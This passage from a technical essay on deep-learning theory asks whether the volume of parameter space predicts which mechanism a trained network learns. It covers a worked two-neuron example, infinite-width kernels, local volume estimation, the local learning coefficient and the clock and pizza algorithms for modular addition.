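P_B(f|S) and P_OPT(f|S) can each be split into parts in the same way. Evidence that the two totals are close limits the size of each part, because no part can exceed its total, but it doesn't determine how either total is split. The invented numbers below show how much the corresponding parts can differ.

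| Function and mechanism | Random sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|
| f, by mechanism a | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| f, by mechanism b | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Total for f** | **0.90** | **0.90** |
| g, by mechanism c | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A researcher who counted functions would find perfect agreement. But if they used volume to predict the mechanism behind f, they would choose mechanism a, and eight out of nine trained networks that compute f use a different one.

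Under random sampling, extra training examples can rule out other functions, but they can't change the relative probability of two mechanisms, a and b, that compute the same function f. Whether a network fits the training set S depends only on its function, so conditioning on S multiplies P(f, a) and P(f, b) by the same factor. In gradient-based training, extra examples can change the relative probability of the two mechanisms because they change the gradients.

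The evidence for very large differences in volume comes from comparing functions. Two mechanisms for the same function could have similar volumes, in which case a bias in training could determine which one the network learns. The looser version of the volume hypothesis could still apply to mechanisms, but only where their volumes differ enough to outweigh that bias.

### A network with two neurons

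A network with two ReLU neurons and no threshold terms is small enough to solve exactly. (The figures for this example are a fresh calculation, not a published result.) Its output is

v₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂x)

and the four weights are independent standard normal draws. The training inputs are all positive, and the target is y = x. On positive inputs, a neuron with a positive w is active and adds vw to the slope of the output, while a neuron with a negative w outputs zero. The network fits when the active neurons' slopes add up to 1.

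An exact fit has probability zero, so the calculation compares how densely the networks of each kind cluster around a slope of 1:

- Exactly one neuron is active with probability 1/2. Its slope is a product of two normal variables, which has density K₀(1)/π at 1, where K₀ is a standard function called a modified Bessel function. The contribution is K₀(1)/(2π) = 0.067.
- Both neurons are active with probability 1/4. The sum of their slopes has density e⁻¹/2 at 1, so the contribution is e⁻¹/8 = 0.046.

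Among random networks that nearly fit, 59% use one active neuron and 41% use two. These are different circuits, but whether they are also different algorithms depends on the level of description, as it does for the parity networks of He and colleagues.

These percentages predict the results of random sampling, but not of training. If a neuron is inactive on every training example, a small change to either of its weights leaves its output at zero, so it receives no gradient and can never switch on. An active neuron can switch off if v starts negative and larger in size than w, because gradient flow then pushes w down to zero before v can turn positive.

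With smaller starting weights, sampling and training favour different numbers of active neurons. If every weight has a spread of 0.1 instead of 1, volume favours two active neurons, because they can share the required slope in many proportions. Random weights this small almost never fit, but the volume shares are still well defined. Under gradient flow from the same distribution, a neuron almost always needs to start with w positive and v above −w to stay active. The probability of this is 3/8, so both neurons meet the condition in 9 runs out of 64, exactly one does in 30, and neither does in the other 25, where the network never fits.

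| Networks that fit, weights with spread 0.1 | One active neuron | Two active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14% | 86% |
| Gradient flow | 77% | 23% |

All these networks compute y = x on positive inputs, so gradient flow and sampling trivially agree on the function probabilities there, but they rank the two circuits in opposite orders. This reversal depends on the spread. With a spread of 1, at least 60% of successful gradient-flow runs end with one active neuron, and sampling also favours one. The example proves that a reversal is possible but doesn't show how common reversals are in larger networks.

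### Untested inputs and complete agreement

The two kinds of network usually behave differently on negative inputs. If both neurons are active on positive inputs, the output is zero for every negative x. If one neuron starts with a negative w, it is active when x is negative and adds a linear term to the output. The training data don't affect that neuron's weights, so their random initial values determine the term's slope.

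The exception is a neuron that training has switched off. Its w is zero, so it outputs zero for every input. A network with one such neuron and one active neuron computes the same function as a network with two active neurons. With a spread of 0.1, about a fifth of the gradient-flow runs that end with one active neuron fit this description.

In the other one-neuron networks, a single test at x = −1 would almost always reveal the second neuron. These networks look identical to the two-neuron networks only because the training inputs cover half the line. On the whole line, they compute different functions. In such cases the question about mechanisms becomes a question about functions on a wider domain, and the original volume hypothesis applies. Likewise, a larger test set would separate some of the mechanisms that Mingard and colleagues' small test sets group together.

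Other mechanisms agree on every possible input. All the networks with two active neurons compute the same function, which is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. With a spread of 1, both neurons contribute a positive slope in about 58% of these networks. In the other 42%, one neuron overshoots and the other subtracts the excess. Deleting a neuron distinguishes the two arrangements, because the remaining slope is between 0 and 1 in the first and above 1 or below 0 in the second. Comparing functions can't determine which arrangement training favours, however many inputs the comparison covers.

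### Why the infinite-width estimate contains no learned features

Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B for their larger networks with a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks. This estimate leaves out both the split between mechanisms and any effect of the training data on the network's features, which are the quantities its hidden neurons compute from the input.

Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, demonstrates this with a two-layer linear network. Let X be the table of inputs, with d numbers per input, and let W be the first-layer weights leading to n hidden neurons. Averaging over the random second-layer weights makes each output normally distributed across the inputs, with covariance

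(1/n) · X W Wᵀ Xᵀ + σ²I

where σ² is the variance of added noise and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the kernel, a table of how similar each pair of inputs looks to the hidden layer. It depends on the first-layer weights only through W Wᵀ/n, which is an average over n neurons. As n grows, this average settles at a fixed value, I/d. All infinitely wide random networks therefore have the same kernel, and conditioning on training data can't favour one kernel over another. In deep linear networks of finite width, Aitchison found that the kernel's variance is proportional to depth divided by width, so making a network 100 times wider cuts the typical variation to a tenth.

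*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also concludes that, in Bayesian learning at infinite width, seeing the data does not change the distribution over the last hidden layer. The Gaussian process therefore describes networks that fit the data by recombining fixed random features. It can give accurate probabilities for functions, but it gives no information about which features a trained network develops.

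Trained networks do develop features. Aitchison examined a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with residual connections, trained with SGD on CIFAR-10. Its kernel was very different from that of the corresponding infinite network and very close to one built from the labels, in which images of the same class are similar.

In Aitchison's theory of deep linear networks, optimising for the single most probable setting of the weights moves the features towards the labels at any width. Sampling from the posterior also does this when the width equals the number of outputs, but the effect shrinks as the network gets wider. Mingard and colleagues' digit network had 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and one output. If the linear theory carries over, sampling would barely move that network's features towards the labels, while optimisation could move them much further. The two methods could therefore agree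 on functions while learning different internal features.

The features are missing partly because of how one takes the infinite-width limit. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified ways of scaling the initial weights and the learning rate as width grows. They proved that, within this class, every stable limit in which the network learns at all either develops features or behaves like a fixed-kernel method, but not both. The standard scaling gives a fixed kernel, and a modified scaling gives feature learning. When they trained networks to represent words as lists of numbers, the fixed-kernel representations of US cities and states looked essentially random, while under the modified scaling cities and states separated as width increased. Yang and Hu add that their result doesn't contradict the feature learning seen in ordinary finite-width networks.

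In every feature-learning limit they consider, the network outputs zero for all inputs at initialisation. This is awkward for explanations based on volume because, if a function means the network's numerical outputs, P(f) is then concentrated on a single function and can't distinguish among those that fit the data.

Random sampling may still be able to find useful features. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) describes another infinite-width limit, in which the number of outputs grows with the width and the Bayesian posterior learns features. Guess-and-check on finite networks also avoids this problem, because every network it finds has hidden layers that can be inspected. In their seven-input experiment, however, Mingard and colleagues compared only the functions.

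### Counting volume for each mechanism

The obvious reply is to measure P(f, a) and P(f, b) separately. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) gives this approach some theoretical support using Turing machines, simple model computers that follow a table of rules. In the paper, a simulator misreads each entry in the table with some probability, which turns separate programs into points in a continuous space. Around a correct program, the loss rises in directions where a misreading changes the output and stays flat where it doesn't.

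One of Murfet and Troiani's programs checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. When it runs for two steps on strings of one or two letters, its loss curves in only 4 of 30 directions. The loss is flatter still for a program that corrects its own errors. Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different amounts of low-loss volume around them, and a Bayesian posterior can assign more probability to one than the other. Murfet and Troiani suggest that the same may hold for neural networks. Their results concern the posterior, not gradient descent, and their construction requires choosing a simulator and an encoding.

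Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, works out a case closer to neural networks, in which the task is to add two numbers a and b modulo p. One mechanism is a lookup table with a separate list of p scores for each of the p² input pairs. The other is a shared rule that uses a single list for all pairs and shifts it according to a + b. Adding a constant to every score in a list doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so each list has p − 1 independent directions that do change them. The lookup table has p²(p − 1) such directions in total, and the shared rule has p − 1. For p = 5, the lookup table has 100 and the shared rule has 4, although their predictions are identical. Each direction contributes a factor of √ε to the volume with excess loss below ε, so in this case the volume shrinks as ε⁵⁰ for the lookup table and as ε² for the shared rule.

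This comparison gives each mechanism its own parameter space, so the shared rule's apparent advantage may not carry over to a real network, which has one set of weights, any of which random sampling can change. Lžičař shows that a shared rule placed inside the larger lookup model has the lookup table's geometry if every change is allowed. In an experiment with p = 5, an ordinary network that had learned the task perfectly had 100 independent directions when all its weights could vary, and 4 when only changes respecting the shared rule were allowed. Untrained networks gave the same two counts, so the count depended on which changes Lžičař permitted, not on what the network had learned. A shared rule therefore doesn't automatically occupy more of a network's parameter space than a lookup table.

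### When one network fits several descriptions

Measuring a mechanism's volume also requires a way to recognise the mechanism, and the usual tests may not give a unique answer. In the small network that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, 85 different circuits could each reproduce the full network's behaviour. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. The two candidate algorithms that passed the intervention test did so in a combined total of 159 different ways.

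As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one valid interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might behave differently. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers.

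This affects the sum at the start of the argument, which assumes that each weight setting belongs to exactly one mechanism. Suppose 70% of f's volume passes the test for algorithm a and 60% passes the test for b. The parts add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the volume passes both tests. We then can't determine which mechanism a trained network uses by comparing their volumes. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control a network's behaviour. A claim that volume selects one mechanism over another needs a stricter standard.

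Researchers can instead sort networks by a stated measurement that puts each one in a single class, whether or not the classes correspond to the networks' true mechanisms. In the two-neuron example, the number of active neurons is such a measurement. Modular addition is a richer case, with two known algorithms called the clock and the pizza. Researchers could also extend the seven-input experiment, which already produced both trained and randomly sampled networks for the same functions. They would take the networks that compute one function, sort them into classes, and compare the proportions of each class among the trained and sampled networks.

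## Measuring the volume around one trained network

Comparing the volumes of two mechanisms would normally require classifying a vast number of random networks. It takes less computation to train one network that uses each mechanism and measure the volume around it. The local volume estimator estimates the probability that random weights are near the trained weights and behave almost identically. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast the low-loss volume around a solution shrinks as the permitted excess loss goes to zero.

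### Shooting rays from the trained weights

Huang and colleagues used an early form of the local volume estimator, which Scherlis and Belrose later improved. It starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction, and searches for the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount. After many such rays, the estimate is

volume ≈ B × average of rᵈ

where d is the number of weights and B is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. With two weights this is π times the average of r², the usual formula for an area measured outward from a central point. The region includes only weights that a straight line can reach from the trained network without crossing the cutoff.

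Huang and colleagues set the cutoff by the loss. Scherlis and Belrose instead use the KL divergence, which compares an altered network's predictions with the trained network's. For each input, it is the sum of p · log(p/q) over the possible outputs, where p and q are the probabilities that the trained and altered networks give each output. They average this over a set of inputs and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The KL divergence is always zero at the trained weights, so the method works even if training stopped short of a minimum. They weight each ray by the density of the initialisation distribution, which avoids infinite volumes and turns the volume into a probability.

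The KL divergence depends only on outputs, so the region could include weights that implement a different mechanism. But the estimate measures the volume around one network, so two networks that compute the same function can have different local volumes.

### Why the plain estimate is far too small

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and the region around it is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along 500 axes and 100 along the other 500. Its volume is 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, times that of the unit ball. A typical ray from the center in a random direction has about half of its squared length along the short axes, so it leaves the region at a distance of about √2. A ball of that radius has (√2)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, times the volume of the unit ball, so the estimate from a typical ray is too low by about 850 orders of magnitude.

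The average over all directions is still correct, but nearly all of it comes from extremely rare directions that almost avoid the short axes. Typical rays in this example give estimates that differ from one another by only around ten orders of magnitude, so a few thousand more rays would not correct the underestimate. Large overestimates are very unlikely, since the chance that the estimate exceeds the true volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the plain estimate as a lower bound, and when several versions of the method disagree, they trust the largest estimate.

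Their improvement, called preconditioning, samples flat directions more often and corrects for this. It multiplies each random direction by a matrix that stretches flat directions and shrinks steep ones while leaving volume unchanged. In the example, the ideal matrix multiplies the short axes by 0.1 and the long ones by 10. In these coordinates, the region is a ball of radius 10, so every ray gives the exact answer of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

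For a real network, the ideal matrix is unknown. Scherlis and Belrose approximated it from the curvature of the loss or, for large networks, from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. On a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, both methods, when they treated each weight separately, gave much larger estimates than plain sampling. Using the full matrix of curvatures worked poorly, which surprised the researchers.

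### A language model and a poisoned image classifier

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) that random weights would match the trained language model Pythia 31M to within 0.01 nats. That is equivalent to fixing nearly 12 digits, on average, of each of the model's roughly 31 million weights. Rounding weights to seven significant digits usually has almost no effect on a language model's outputs, so 12 seems too many. Some of the excess could come from weights that have moved far from their typical starting values, but the method is probably still underestimating the volume. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how accurate their estimates are.

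They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, while the other was "poisoned" with Huang and colleagues' extra loss term, which rewards wrong answers. The poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller local volume, measured with or without preconditioning. Its volume was also smaller when they measured it using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

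For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when the two networks' performance on unseen images also began to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra loss term slowed learning at first, and that local volume tends to fall as a network learns. If so, a network can have a larger volume just because it has learned less, and comparing volumes is informative only when the networks fit the training data equally well.

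The final result is consistent with the volume hypothesis but is not a strong test of it, because the extra loss term, not a difference in volume, led training to the worse solution. The two networks also compute different functions, so the result doesn't compare two mechanisms for the same function.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted λ from singular learning theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. For small ε,

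V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. Usually the power ε^λ matters most. The table shows λ for three losses with two weights, x and y.

| Loss | λ at the origin | Volume left after dividing ε by 16 |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1/16 |
| x² (y has no effect) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x⁴y² | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The logarithm matters at points such as the one where the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0 cross in the earlier network w₂·w₁·x with target 0. The loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at that point, so the volume shrinks slightly more slowly than √ε.

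If the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, and flat directions reduce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, therefore describes a low λ as a sign of low effective complexity. Lau and colleagues interpret λ more exactly as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves. In Lžičař's comparison of ways to add two numbers, λ was 50 for the lookup table and 2 for the shared rule.

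However, this kind of complexity depends on the model, so a solution with a low λ doesn't always have a short description. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model that outputs w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ is 1/2, and f₂ at w = 0, where λ is only 1/16, so the lookup table has far more low-loss volume around it. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and think λ might depend less on the choice of model in real networks, but they have not shown this.

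Scherlis and Belrose found that the local volume of Pythia 31M shrank roughly as ε^(d/2), as if the model had no flat directions. They suggest that the KL divergence has fewer flat directions than the training loss, or that weighting by the initialisation distribution hides the flat directions. The scaling could also come from measuring volume along rays. Even if half of all directions were completely flat, a typical ray would still point partly along the steep ones, so its length would shrink as √ε. Raising that length to the power of d gives ε^(d/2), whatever the true λ.

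### Free energy and the amount of data

With n training examples, a region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy:

F = −log ∫ exp(−n·L(w)) · p(w) dw ≈ nL + λ log n

The integral covers the region, L(w) is the average training loss at weights w, and p(w) is the prior density. In the approximation, L is the loss at the solution.

The λ log n term comes from the volume formula. Weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n contribute little to the integral, because exp(−n × excess) is close to zero. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n.

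The formula describes a trade-off between fit and volume. Suppose solution a has λ = 10 and solution b has λ = 12, but b's average loss per example is lower by 0.01 nats.

| Training examples | b's advantage from lower loss | a's advantage from lower λ | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 13.8 nats | a, by about 45 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 20 nats | 15.2 nats | b, by about 120 to 1 |

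The preference switches at about 1,460 examples, because b's advantage grows in proportion to n, while a's grows only in proportion to log n. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses learning coefficients to compare the solutions involved in grokking. Murfet and Troiani point out that a program that makes some errors can likewise have a higher posterior probability than a correct one until there is enough data.

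Two mechanisms that compute exactly the same function have the same loss on every dataset, so the nL terms cancel. If their values of λ are 10 and 12, the odds in favour of the first grow as n². The odds change because free energy includes nearby weights that compute the function only approximately, and extra examples rule out a larger share of these around the solution with the higher λ. The earlier result, that extra examples can't change the relative probability of two mechanisms for the same function under random sampling, covered only weights that compute the function exactly.

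All of this concerns the Bayesian posterior. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ plays a similar role in SGD, but say the rigorous results cover only Bayesian learning.

### Why rescaling a network changes its curvature but not λ

An older way to measure the volume around a solution uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. In a well-known 2017 paper, Dinh and colleagues objected that one can change the curvature without changing the function the network computes.

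For example, suppose a network outputs v · ReLU(w·x), where w is positive, and should output 1 when x is 1. If the loss is ½(vw − 1)², every solution has vw = 1, and the steepest curvature of the loss there is v² + w². The curvature is 2 when both weights are 1, but about 100 when w = 10 and v = 0.1. The two networks compute the same function and so generalise equally well, although one minimum is about 50 times sharper than the other. Curvature alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalises.

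At both solutions λ is 1/2, because the loss rises quadratically in one direction and is flat along the curve vw = 1. Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, smoothly reversible change of the weights that preserves the loss. Near a solution, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so it can change c in the volume formula but not the exponent.

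Rescaling can, however, change both the volume at a fixed ε and the local volume estimate. The two solutions in the example differ only by a rescaling and lie on the same curved strip of low-loss weights, but straight rays from each reach different parts of it. The estimator can therefore assign them different volumes.

### Constant factors and equivalent copies

λ is unaffected by such rescalings because it leaves out c, but c can affect which solution has more volume. Suppose again that a has λ = 10 and b has λ = 12, that their losses are equal, and that c is 10⁸ times larger for b. Then b has more volume until ε falls below 10⁻⁴. The posterior concentrates on parameters with an excess loss of up to roughly 1/n, so it would favor b until there were about 10,000 training examples. Murfet and Troiani expect such lower-order terms to matter when comparing programs, and regard λ as a starting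 point rather than a complete theory.

The number of equivalent copies of a solution also matters, because each reordering of the neurons in a hidden layer can have its own low-loss region. Neither λ nor the local volume reflects the number of copies, because both describe the region around a single setting of the weights.

Two mechanisms can have very different numbers of copies. Suppose mechanism a uses ten neurons in a layer of 100, each for a different job, and leaves the rest switched off. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to assign the ten jobs to neurons. Reordering the unused neurons creates no further copies if their weights can vary freely within a single region. If mechanism b uses all 100 neurons for different jobs, it has 100! copies, or about 10¹⁵⁸. Mechanism b therefore has about 10¹³⁸ times as many copies, an advantage of 318 nats. With 10,000 training examples, a's λ would have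 to be about 35 lower than b's to offset this, if c were the same for both.

### Estimating λ by sampling

An exact calculation of λ uses a technique from algebraic geometry that is impractical for most networks. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ by sampling weights around the trained network with Langevin dynamics. The estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights)

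For instance, with a million examples, n / log n is about 72,400, so an average increase in loss of 0.001 gives a λ of about 72.

The sampler draws weights with a density proportional to exp(−(n / log n) × excess loss). If the volume with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss under this density is λ · log n / n, so multiplying it by n / log n gives λ. When the loss is quadratic, each direction contributes 1/2 to λ.

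In practice, the sampler uses small batches of data, and an extra force pulls it back towards the trained weights. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the samples need to spread far enough to cover the minimum but not so far that they include neighbouring minima.

Langevin samplers lack a convergence guarantee for networks with flat directions because the standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out in *From Global to Local*. Even deep linear networks violate this assumption, because they multiply several weight matrices together without any activation function, which makes their squared-error loss a polynomial of degree twice the number of layers. If the gradient grows too fast, Langevin dynamics with finite steps can diverge.

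Deep linear networks are still useful for testing the method because their exact λ is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on random networks with up to about 100 million weights. All five could give accurate estimates on average, but only at suitable step sizes. Many runs of the basic Langevin sampler diverged at the step sizes that made its average error close to zero. Two versions that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They were also better at ranking networks by λ, and ranking matters more than exact values when comparing two mechanisms.

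These tests don't establish that the estimates are accurate for nonlinear networks, where the true λ is usually unknown. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all led to a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. Most of these networks had a training loss near zero. Training settings can therefore change which of several well-fitting solutions SGD finds, so knowing the λ of each solution isn't enough to predict which one it will find.

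### How a program's structure affects λ

For Turing machines, Murfet and Troiani can trace the shape of the loss back to the program itself. For each entry i in the program's table of rules and each input x, they count the ways in which a single misreading of that entry makes the final output wrong. They call this count the influence gᵢ(x). For a polynomial that has the same λ as the loss, the second derivative with respect to entries i and j is

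2 × average over inputs of gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x)

This formula connects curvature to how a program divides up its work. Suppose a program uses one set of rules for strings that start with A and another set for strings that start with B. Misreading a rule from one set can't affect the strings handled by the other, so for any pair of rules from different sets, at least one has zero influence on each input. The second derivative for every such pair is therefore zero. A program that used the same rules for both kinds of string could produce identical outputs without having these zeros.

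Programs that tolerate errors have a lower λ. If one misreading spoils the output, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to the misreading probability w, and the loss rises as w². If it takes two misreadings, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to w², and the loss rises as w⁴. This lowers each entry's contribution to λ from 1/2 to at most 1/4.

Murfet and Troiani apply this to their program that checks whether a string contains an A. For 24 of the 30 possible kinds of misreading, a single error never changes the output on the six strings they tested. If only these 24 can occur, λ is at most 6, compared with 12 if the loss were quadratic in every direction. The bound doesn't cover the full program, because a single error of any of the other six kinds can change the output.

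They also examine a second program for the same task, found by an automated search in earlier work. It writes different symbols and moves differently along the tape. When the only possible error is misreading the rule that tells the program to accept after seeing an A, both programs have λ = 1/2. Two different programs can therefore respond identically to errors in one rule, and any preference for one over the other would have to come from the other rules or from the terms that λ leaves out.

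## Two algorithms for modular addition: the clock and the pizza

Addition modulo p is ordinary addition that wraps around at p, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. It is the best-studied task for asking whether volume predicts mechanism because researchers know several ways for a network to do it. There are also few enough inputs to check them all. Most of the experiments use p = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs, so two networks that label every pair correctly compute the same function.

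*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small changes to a network's design can change which algorithm it learns from the same data. Later papers dispute how different the algorithms are.

### Adding angles or averaging points

For each number from 0 to p − 1, the network learns a list of coordinates, known as its embedding. After training, pairs of these coordinates often place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point

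(cos ka, sin ka), where k = 2πf/p

The whole number f is the circle's frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock. At frequency 3, each number sits three places past the one before it. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had earlier found in a small language-model-style network, adds the two angles:

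1. Place a and b on the circle, at angles ka and kb.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point at angle k(a + b). Its first coordinate is cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb, and its second is sin ka · cos kb + cos ka · sin kb.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

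1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the clock.
2. Average the two points. The average lies on the line through the centre at angle k(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(k(a − b)/2)| from the centre.
3. Double the angle of the average, keeping its distance from the centre the same.
4. Give every possible answer c the score |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

Pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the different sums divide the disc into slices. An average can fall on either side of the centre, in directions 180° apart. Doubling the angle makes that difference 360°, so both directions give the same result. ReLU neurons can approximate this doubling because |cos θ| − |sin θ| is close to cos 2θ, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

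To add 8 and 6 modulo 12 at frequency 1, both algorithms place 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°. The clock adds these angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The pizza averages the points (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) to get (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° also gives 420°, so the pizza also picks 2, but its scores are 0.87 times the clock's.

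The pizza fails when the numbers are six apart. To add 7 and 1, the clock adds 210° and 30° to get 240°, the position of 8. The pizza's average falls on the centre, so the extra factor is 0 and every answer scores 0. The same happens with 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, although the three sums are different.

Using several frequencies reduces this problem. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, but at frequency 3, numbers ten apart are nearly opposite, with a factor of 0.03. At frequency 17, the same pairs have a factor of 0.93, so adding the scores from both circles gives a usable answer.

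The clock also benefits from using several frequencies. When p = 59, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994 at frequency 1, barely below the correct answer's score of 1, but −0.24 at frequency 17. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. By its bound, when p = 59, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving every wrong answer a score at least 10% lower than the correct one. When p = 5,900, eight frequencies are enough for the same guarantee.

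### Networks with and without attention

The networks in these experiments are transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. A transformer's attention step replaces the information at each input position with a weighted sum of the information at all positions. The weights depend on the input, so attention can multiply one function of the input by another, as the clock algorithm requires.

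Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same constant, so that it added the two embeddings. Both models then applied a layer of ReLU neurons. They trained the networks on 80% of the input pairs, with strong weight decay, and kept those that reached 100% accuracy on the other 20%.

"The Clock and the Pizza" examines one network of each kind in detail. It isolates three circles in the constant-attention network, one at a time, and compares the resulting scores with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it was zero for particular differences between a and b, as expected from the extra factor in the pizza formula. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%, while the standard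 network still got every pair right.

The constant-attention network made up the shortfall with three more circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each has twice the frequency of one of the first three, so numbers that were nearly opposite now nearly coincide. In the example modulo 12, doubling the frequency puts both 7 and 1 at 60°, so their average has the full length of 1. With all six circles, the network reached 100% accuracy.

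To classify many networks automatically, the researchers used two measures:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. For 100 random choices of a, b and c, they computed the gradient of c's score with respect to each embedding and took the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its value is 1. For an ideal clock, the gradients differ in direction by k(a − b), and the average is 0.
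- **Distance irrelevance** uses only the scores of the correct answers. It is the average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. An ideal pizza's value is 0, because the difference fixes the score. Values for clock networks are typically between 0.4 and 1.

| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
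| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Neither measure identifies the algorithm by itself. A network that first adds the embeddings has nearly symmetric gradients whatever its neurons compute next. An ideal clock gives every correct answer the same score, so its distance irrelevance would be zero divided by zero. A high value therefore depends on how a real network differs from the ideal clock.

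### Changing the attention gradually

Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × ordinary attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

They drew a random α between 0 and 1 for each run. The network's width was 128 in one set of runs and varied from 32 to 512 in another. Networks with a low α mostly learned the pizza and those with a high α mostly learned the clock, with a sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher α.

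Their explanation is that widening the network gives the ReLU layer more capacity but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number. Following this trend, they trained networks of width 1,024 with ordinary attention. After several tries, one met their definition of a pizza, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.16, so ordinary attention makes the clock possible but doesn't guarantee it.

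Zhong and colleagues say the starting weights also matter, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much. Because α varied from run to run, the results don't show how often runs with the same α and width learn each algorithm.

Some networks fell between the two types, possibly because some of their circles worked like a clock and others like a pizza. The balance can also shift during training. In one run with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

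Most networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings close enough to circles to be included in the main comparison. Among transformers with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% did. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not analyze the algorithms those networks used, leaving that to future work.

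They also tested simple networks without attention. Those that concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them were often non-circular and tended to have very high distance irrelevance. One circular example had a pattern of scores similar but not identical to the clock's, so high distance irrelevance isn't enough to identify a clock.

### How the neurons double the angle

Zhong and colleagues worked out the doubling step by examining the weights of one network. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 constant-attention networks from different seeds and found a general description of the step.

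Each neuron works mainly with one frequency and responds most strongly when the average of the two points lies in a particular direction, φ. It then raises the scores of answers near the angle 2φ. If many neurons cover all directions evenly, their total contribution is close to an integral over the full circle:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 − φ)] · cos(kc − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

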